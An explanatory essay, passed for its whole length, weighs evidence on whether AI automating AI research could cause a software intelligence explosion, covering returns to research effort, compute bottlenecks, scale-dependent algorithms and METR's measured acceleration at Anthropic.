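Thorstad thinks the growth the singularity hypothesis needs is very unlikely to last. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because spending grew enormously.

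AI researchers have used up some easy gains too. They can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and they have already corrected an early mistake in balancing model size against the amount of training text.

But the loop can speed up even as research productivity falls. Chip performance that doubles every two years doubles about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. If chip research became 18 times less productive over that period, keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research each year by the end, or 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5, close to Forethought's separate estimate for AI chips. Each doubling of research effort thus produced far more than one doubling of performance, so in Thorstad's best-known example, AI researchers could have kept the loop accelerating if they had been able to do all the work.

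Other evidence supports Thorstad. The study Forethought uses found almost no improvement in nearly half of the algorithm families it examined, so a high r is far from universal. Thorstad also points out that fast growth often levels off. A 1960 model fitted to world population growth predicted an infinite population in 2026. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, since software on a fixed set of chips cannot improve forever.

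The remaining disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1 clearly don't meet that standard. Forethought concludes from similar evidence that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely". Someone who initially thinks an explosion is very unlikely can accept every estimate of r and still agree with Thorstad.

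Ramez Naam, whose older argument about the difficulty of designing minds implied an r of ½, published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the piece as arguing that an explosion is not imminent. That claim is weaker than Thorstad's, because the feedback could be too weak today, while people still do much of the research, and become strong enough once AI does nearly all of it.

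### Tadepalli's simulations

Tadepalli estimates how close the loop is to accelerating while AI still does only part of the research. His model has one r for efficiency on tasks AI can already do and another for AI's capability to take over more tasks. Both must be above 1 for the loop to accelerate.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year), by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year), which gives 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four estimates. He prefers the one that tracks the cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, because cheaper running means more AI researchers on the same chips. After removing the effect of better hardware, that estimate is 3.2-fold a year.

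No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly:

1. METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Since 2023, it has doubled about every 131 days.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more compute for the rest.
3. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
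4. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61.

The result is 3.45, well above the threshold. With each doubling of cumulative research effort, the most that people and unlimited AI labour could achieve together would grow about 11-fold.

Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from ranges that cover the published evidence:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
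|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress are fast enough, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

He warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose and is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

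The data are weak, as Tadepalli says. The staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, and the prices for running models cover only April 2024 to November 2025. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, which could make an explosion look too likely. But it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely a more efficient one, which could have the opposite effect.

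### Why the estimates differ

All these authors accept that ideas get harder to find. Much of their disagreement about r arises because they count different kinds of progress. The table shows several measured rates divided by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff.

| What counts as efficiency progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithms that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
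| Less arithmetic to match GPT-2, since 2019 | 1.6–1.7 times | About 0.6 |
| Tadepalli's combined estimate | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Lower cost of running a model at a fixed score | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI's best guess for training, including better data | 10 times | 2.7 |

These values are only illustrative, because the rates cover different years and research staff has not always grown as fast as it does now. If it grew more slowly in the earlier period, the first two values of r should be higher, but no plausible correction would make all five values agree.

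For a loop on fixed chips, the right rate of software progress counts gains from better data that AI can produce, but not gains that require larger training runs. It probably lies between the extremes in the table, though nobody has measured it directly. Epoch AI's author thinks existing estimates of r assume too low a rate of software progress, which would make an explosion more likely. He also thinks they include gains credited to researchers that came from more compute, which would make it less likely. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than before, but still sees about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

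All the estimates also come from periods when research effort grew fairly steadily. Epoch AI points out that they may therefore be misleading if AI makes research effort grow much faster.

### How much room software has left

Even a strong loop can run only until software is nearly as good as a given set of chips allows. The remaining room for improvement is called headroom. For comparison, Forethought assumes that a person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn everything they know by the age of 30. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶, so software that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 500 times less compute, an improvement of nine doublings.

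This comparison is very rough. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power would put the gain anywhere from 5-fold to 50,000-fold. The comparison also counts 30 years of the brain's operations but not the evolution that shaped the brain before birth.

A 500-fold gain in efficiency would be large whether or not r is above 1. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32 when AI takes over all AI research, with 8 as the middle value. If efficiency now doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated in 2025, an eightfold speedup would shorten the first doubling to about three weeks. If that doubling takes a month instead, and losses from working in parallel are again ignored, the nine doublings needed for a 500-fold gain take about six months with r = 1.2 and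 a little over three years with r = 0.7. A lower r would therefore delay the gain without preventing it, as long as r did not fall much further on the way.

Software could probably surpass human efficiency. Forethought argues that people are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings possible, since they are merely the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science. It is much harder to say how far software could surpass them. One estimate relies on Chinchilla scaling, a formula published in 2022 that relates a language model's errors to its size and the amount of text it learns from. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) illustrates the result as an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts the estimate.

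There is good reason to doubt the formula here. Researchers fitted it to ordinary language models. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, and nobody has trained anything like so small a brain on so much experience. The formula also estimates how well a model predicts the next token, which may be a poor guide to how well it could do research. The comparison with human learning is crude too, but it is at least based on a system that exists and can do science.

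### Whether training data would run out first

The loop could also stall if models run out of data to learn from. If they improve mainly by learning from human writing, and developers have already used most of the good writing, more efficient algorithms may bring smaller and smaller gains. This objection is more serious because data has been important to past progress. But developers now produce much of the best data instead of finding it, which suggests a way around the problem.

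Producing training data still takes a lot of human work. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Part of that spending pays for reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and a program scores its attempts. If only human experts can write and check these environments, producing them becomes one of the human tasks that hold back the loop in Tadepalli's model. If AI can build them itself, the supply grows with the loop, and an Epoch AI article raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

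Davidson argues in the podcast that data shortages would not stop an intelligence explosion. His case is most convincing for AI research, because much of that work can be scored automatically. In the speedrun, for example, an agent can propose a change, train the model and learn within minutes whether it helped, without any new human-written text. Data is more likely to run short for tasks such as choosing a long-term research direction, where results take months to appear or only an expert can judge them.

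On the podcast, Davidson also doubts that the loop would stop if AI excelled in the laboratory but failed in the real world. Software research takes place almost entirely on computers, so this weakness would matter mainly once further progress depended on building new chips.

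## Whether algorithm research needs more chips

Researchers need chips to find better algorithms, even though those algorithms can run on existing chips. Theory rarely shows whether a change to a model will help, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

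The most serious form of the hardware objection is that algorithm research itself needs more chips. Suppose a company has a million AI researchers but no new chips. At first they can speed up progress by cancelling wasteful experiments and designing better ones. After that, they have to wait for time on the same chips to test each new idea. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows however many researchers the company adds.

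### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists express this objection with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the resulting rate of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The share a is roughly the percentage by which 1% more compute would raise the rate of progress today. The exponent ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and a shortage of one input limits how much more of the other can raise Y.

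Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute fixed at 1:

1. With a thousand times as much labour, L^ρ falls from 1 to about 0.25. The sum in the brackets is then about 0.626, and raising it to the power −5 gives 10.4.
2. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero, which leaves 0.5 in the brackets.
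3. Since 0.5^(−5) = 32, progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as today.

The ceiling moves a great deal when ρ changes slightly:

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 times | 102 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
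| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ, which come from other parts of the economy, range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

In general, the ceiling equals a^(1/ρ), so it also depends on a. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute. In a competitive market, that share should roughly match what compute contributes. With a = 2/3 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is only 7.6 times today's speed, so the figure of 32 is best read as an illustration.

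Even under a ceiling, AI could advance very quickly for a while. At 32 times today's speed, a decade of progress would take under four months. But AI cannot keep advancing that fast once research effort stops growing and ideas keep getting harder to find.

### What spending at AI companies suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what the loop needs on a fixed stock of chips. In terms of r, the doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort, there are three cases:

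- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1−a) × r has to be above 1. With a = 2/3, this means an r above 3.
- If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They then estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the ratio. The elasticity σ is the percentage change in compute per researcher for each 1% change in wages relative to the price of compute.

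Whitfill and Wu analysed 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They ran one analysis with the compute input measured in arithmetic operations and another with it measured in near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the company's main training runs.

| Data | σ, counting operations | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
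|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A σ of 2.58 means that labour easily replaces compute, so limited compute puts no ceiling on research progress. If σ is near zero, however, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

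The two methods disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per researcher. This strong response to the lower price implies a σ of 2. Now suppose the company's main training runs and near-frontier experiments also come to use a thousand times as much compute. Each of these experiments then costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. It has cut back much less than the price rose, which implies a σ of 0.5. The same purchases therefore make labour appear to be a good substitute for compute but a poor one for experiments.

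Whitfill and Wu see merit in each method. The data for operations are better. But accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if operations were the right measure.

The data on experiments are very weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how compute was split between research and training, for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate shows only how staff numbers changed with prices. The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as OpenAI's final runs, though the two may define research differently.

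The first result is also less solid than it looks. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently gives a σ of 0.89. Taken literally, that implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's speed when a is 0.5, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

They conclude that the answer depends on whether progress needs experiments at frontier scale. If small experiments are good enough, a software intelligence explosion could happen with little extra compute. If they aren't, a lack of compute may stop it. Both later co-wrote a 2026 paper with Cunningham and colleagues in which they call these findings inconclusive.

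### What researchers would lose with fewer chips

Another way to judge how much compute matters is to estimate how much researchers would slow down with less of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses, based partly on answers to poll questions, that researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted. His guess implies that progress grows as compute to the power 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If σ is 1, the loop then needs an r above about 1.7, which is much easier to reach than the 3 implied by spending shares.

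Greenblatt's guess is about researchers losing compute, whereas an intelligence explosion would add far more labour to the same compute. With a = 0.4 and ρ = 0, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress 2.5 times, and adding labour can speed it up without limit. With ρ = −0.4, the same cut slows progress 3.3 times, but added labour can raise the speed to only about ten times today's. Nobody can tell a 2.5-fold slowdown from a 3.3-fold one by intuition, so the guess is useful for estimating a but almost useless for estimating ρ.

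Chips also matter more once AI does the research. In a discussion of an article by Josephson, Greenblatt estimates that cutting an AI company's compute to a fifth would slow today's human researchers by a factor of about 2. The same cut would slow fully automated research by a factor of about 3.5, because the company could run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. In its main model, experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete). If the number of researchers keeps growing as before, time horizon growth falls by about 45% instead. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they don't test whether algorithm research needs that much compute.

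### Stretching the formula

Davidson thinks economists' estimates overstate how scarce compute would be for AI researchers, partly because the estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two. In an intelligence explosion, it would change by a factor of thousands or millions.

If a = 0.5 in the formula, doubling the labour makes progress 41% faster when ρ is 0 and 40% faster when ρ is −0.2, a difference few economic datasets could detect. With a million times the labour, progress is 1,000 times as fast when ρ is 0 and 24 times as fast when ρ is −0.2. Data on small increases in labour therefore cannot settle what happens with very large ones. This weakens Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing, but it doesn't show that labour can replace compute, since the real limit could also be lower than the formula predicts.

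Davidson adds that estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because industries reorganise to make better use of whatever has become plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because a company would probably need experiments to learn which new ways of working succeed, and those experiments would use the same chips.

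### Smaller experiments

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Software progress then increases the supply of both AI researchers and experiments. In the formula, doubling K and L together doubles Y whatever the value of ρ, so the loop again needs only an r above 1.

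More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips if a test model of fixed ability remains useful. Greater efficiency does not help if researchers instead need experiments close in size to the company's best model. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm increases what the company can do with its research compute and its training compute by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

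Davidson answers that near-frontier experiments have become much rarer over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow down, so these experiments cannot have been essential. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which progress is proportional to the number of such experiments. However, the number of researchers also grew quickly, which may have hidden a slowdown.

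The experiments that leading companies consider small have grown too. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) notes that these companies now call a test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips small, although few researchers could have run one several years ago. Experiments could not keep growing this way if the stock of chips were fixed.

Individual inventions support Davidson's position more clearly. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the number of operations used to train GPT-2. But this count weights minor adjustments and breakthroughs equally. Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, the compute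 required doubled every year.

### Better choice of experiments

More capable researchers might also learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this directly by giving AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or improving a small language model. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

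The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025.

In the formula, choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding compute, so it raises the ceiling. A 2.3-fold gain over today's researchers would raise a ceiling of 32 to about 74. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability of an explosion driven by better choice of experiments alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the trend continues and applies equally to research at leading companies.

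There are several reasons to doubt that it does. Every problem fitted on one chip, and scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54 times, though the experts had worked with the scoring method. The models mostly reached good scores sooner rather than going far beyond them. Their final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months. None of the 540 solutions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component.

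One part of the study comes close to testing whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting. It began to make numerical predictions of results and to set conditions for cancelling experiments early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the 95% range was 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

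The models are also learning to predict how an experiment will turn out, which could make running it unnecessary. A crude way to predict an experiment's score is to repeat the previous one. On 1,173 past experiments, the best model had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that method and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap in late 2030.

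### Better researchers and other routes

The economic estimates describe what happens when a company adds workers, but an intelligence explosion would also make the workers more intelligent and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If they are right, human talent alone could exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that follows from ρ = −0.4. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and top researchers may be better largely because they choose better experiments, so the gains from talent and from better experiments should not both be counted in full.

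Davidson also finds low ceilings implausible. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could probably speed up progress at least 30-fold, because they could save so much computing power by stopping failed experiments early and optimising every part of the software. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and it assumes that a = 0.5. With a = 2/3, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12, which is closer to zero than any of the economic estimates he cites.

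His last reply is that AI can improve in several ways, and only one of them has to avoid the shortage of compute. Better tools around a model, for example, may need few large experiments. But each route has to offer large gains. By Amdahl's law, if one part of a system uses half the compute, reducing that part's compute to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is likely to cause spurts of progress, which end when the easily improved parts are nearly perfect.

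Overall, Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He expects a shortage of compute to matter little at first, but perhaps a great deal once research labour has grown 100,000-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. This makes a shortage of chips more limiting, because a company with a fixed stock of chips gains less from such algorithms and may fail to notice them.

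The most important example is the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which took larger training runs. Extending this trend to the size of training runs in 2017 gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times.

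They then estimated where the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from, at the size of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

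The first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the progress, counted in doublings. In small training runs, all known improvements together gave less than a hundredfold gain, even with generous allowances for better data.

Growth in training runs can therefore look like a steady stream of inventions. If developers keep using the same kind of transformer and only make it larger, its advantage over an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, although its advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size does not grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

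The main weakness of this work is that its experiments were small. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the trend to about 100,000 times as many operations. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. On the other hand, they may understate how much depends on scale. They count "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold improvement, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other.

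### Whether small experiments would miss them

Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better. Suppose a new method is half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tests it only at 10¹⁸ operations will reject it, even though it would be 32 times as efficient as the old method at 10²⁴.

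A more careful researcher could still find it. Tests at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations would give relative efficiencies of one eighth, one quarter and one half, and the pattern would suggest trying a larger run. Greenblatt makes this point against Josephson, who argued that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Greenblatt thinks the important question is whether small experiments can predict large gains that appear only at scale.

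Greenblatt adds that researchers originally found Josephson's three main examples in tiny experiments. These examples were the transformer, mixture of experts, and multi-query attention, a way of reducing the memory a model needs. Each experiment took at most about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a ten-millionth of a current frontier run. A single H100 could do that many in several hours. Josephson's team also tested only one algorithm that they considered dependent on scale, multi-query attention. They measured its effect on the model's errors, although its purpose is to make a finished model more efficient to run.

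Greenblatt has the better argument about these three examples, but they cannot settle the general question. The transformer was already much better than its rivals at small sizes, so small tests were bound to favour it. Researchers would usually have dropped an idea that looked bad in small tests, so it would not appear on a list of famous inventions. The opposite mistake is better documented. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." AI researchers with few chips could therefore waste much of their effort on improvements that fail at large scale.

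Some ideas may only be useful in large models. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers works only if the model sometimes gets them right, and a model as weak as GPT-2 rarely would on hard problems. Epoch AI suggests that even if somebody had thought of such training, it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model that size.

The dependence on scale could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that larger training runs may let researchers explore algorithms that nobody has had the means to try. An explosion that begins after companies have built much larger data centres would then start with many discoveries within reach, and past progress on smaller machines would be a poor guide to how many. So even if finding the best algorithms requires new chips, companies may already have bought enough by the time AI can do the research.

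### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test, which Ho and Whitfill propose, would be to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that check how well algorithms found in small runs work in larger ones. The first test could use AI agents instead of people, which would let experimenters vary labour over a much wider range than economists observe. For example, they could give groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents the same number of chips and see whether progress levels off.

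No published study appears to have done this at a useful scale. *TasteVal* varied how much a model thought, but it used one chip and one line of experiments at a time. The second test is harder for outsiders, because checking an algorithm at frontier scale requires a frontier training run. AI companies already have relevant records, including which ideas passed small tests and then failed in large ones. They hold most of the data that would settle these questions, and Forethought argued for publishing it in a November 2026 podcast.

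## Measured acceleration at AI companies and its causes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Later in November, OpenAI reported that one measure of its models' progress had sped up about sevenfold. If a shortage of chips already held back the loop of AI improving AI, AI labour could not produce such a speed-up unless the supply of chips also grew faster. But a company can also speed up for one-off reasons, which would not be evidence of a loop.

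### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and worked the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

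The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

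Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

The forum writer dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of task that AI can complete. If the line becomes twice as steep, that length doubles in half the time. When its exponent p is above 1, the growth equation predicts that doubling times keep shrinking, which one change of slope cannot show.

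Part of the change may also have been a jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models more capable than its earlier Opus family. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a sudden rise at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks later. Progress still sped up, but by less than the headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the scores of unreleased models rule out a jump with no change of slope, though one could argue for it from released models alone. METR also judged a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

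### How METR divides the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It based this on data from Anthropic, which included the compute used in each area of training and internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning. This is the assessment's most important finding for the hardware objection, because it means progress sped up without training compute growing faster than usual.

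Anthropic's stock of chips was still growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if the stock were fixed. Training compute is also only part of the total, so progress could have sped up without larger training runs if Anthropic had given its researchers more chips for experiments. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway.

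METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast under the 1.9 estimate, or about 1.3 times as fast under the 1.4 estimate. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. A third favoured an explanation that the published version replaces with "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

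AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". The loop that METR measured therefore still included people, who used AI to get more done.

METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but was not confident about this. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR considered a shortage of experiment compute and dismissed it for good reasons. Anthropic also withheld estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of forecasts. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

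Some of Anthropic's figures are consistent with METR's. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

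### How much labour a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the research labour behind it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through both chips and software. If software used to supply half of the growth, and chips keep their old pace, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast.
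2. Software progress needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, which takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the present gain at perhaps 10 times.

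A tenfold gain in this sense means that every researcher does ten days' work each day. In informal polls by METR, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's figure, but it is weak evidence because the staff voted with emoji. Kwa had concluded from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output in the spring of 2026, which does not come close to showing a tenfold gain.

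The second step assumes that labour can replace experiment compute fairly easily, which the hardware objection disputes. The formula for combining labour and compute gives the labour needed under other assumptions. The table sets the share a at 0.5 and assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before.

| ρ | Labour for software progress 2.5 times as fast | Labour for 3 times as fast | Ceiling on speed |
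|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times | 9 times | None |
| −0.2 | 8 times | 12 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 11 times | 22 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | Impossible | Impossible | 2 times |

If AI labour caused most of a true doubling, a ρ of −1 is hard to defend. The other values all remain possible, because nobody knows whether labour rose 6-fold or 20-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise concludes that the speed-up is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck. He adds that it does not test the versions he finds more plausible, in which compute caps progress at several times today's pace.

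Even this modest conclusion depends on the higher estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software progress needs to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which is below every ceiling in the table. But if compute's share is two thirds instead of half, the ceiling for ρ = −0.4 drops from 5.7 to 2.8, and Anthropic might already be close to it.

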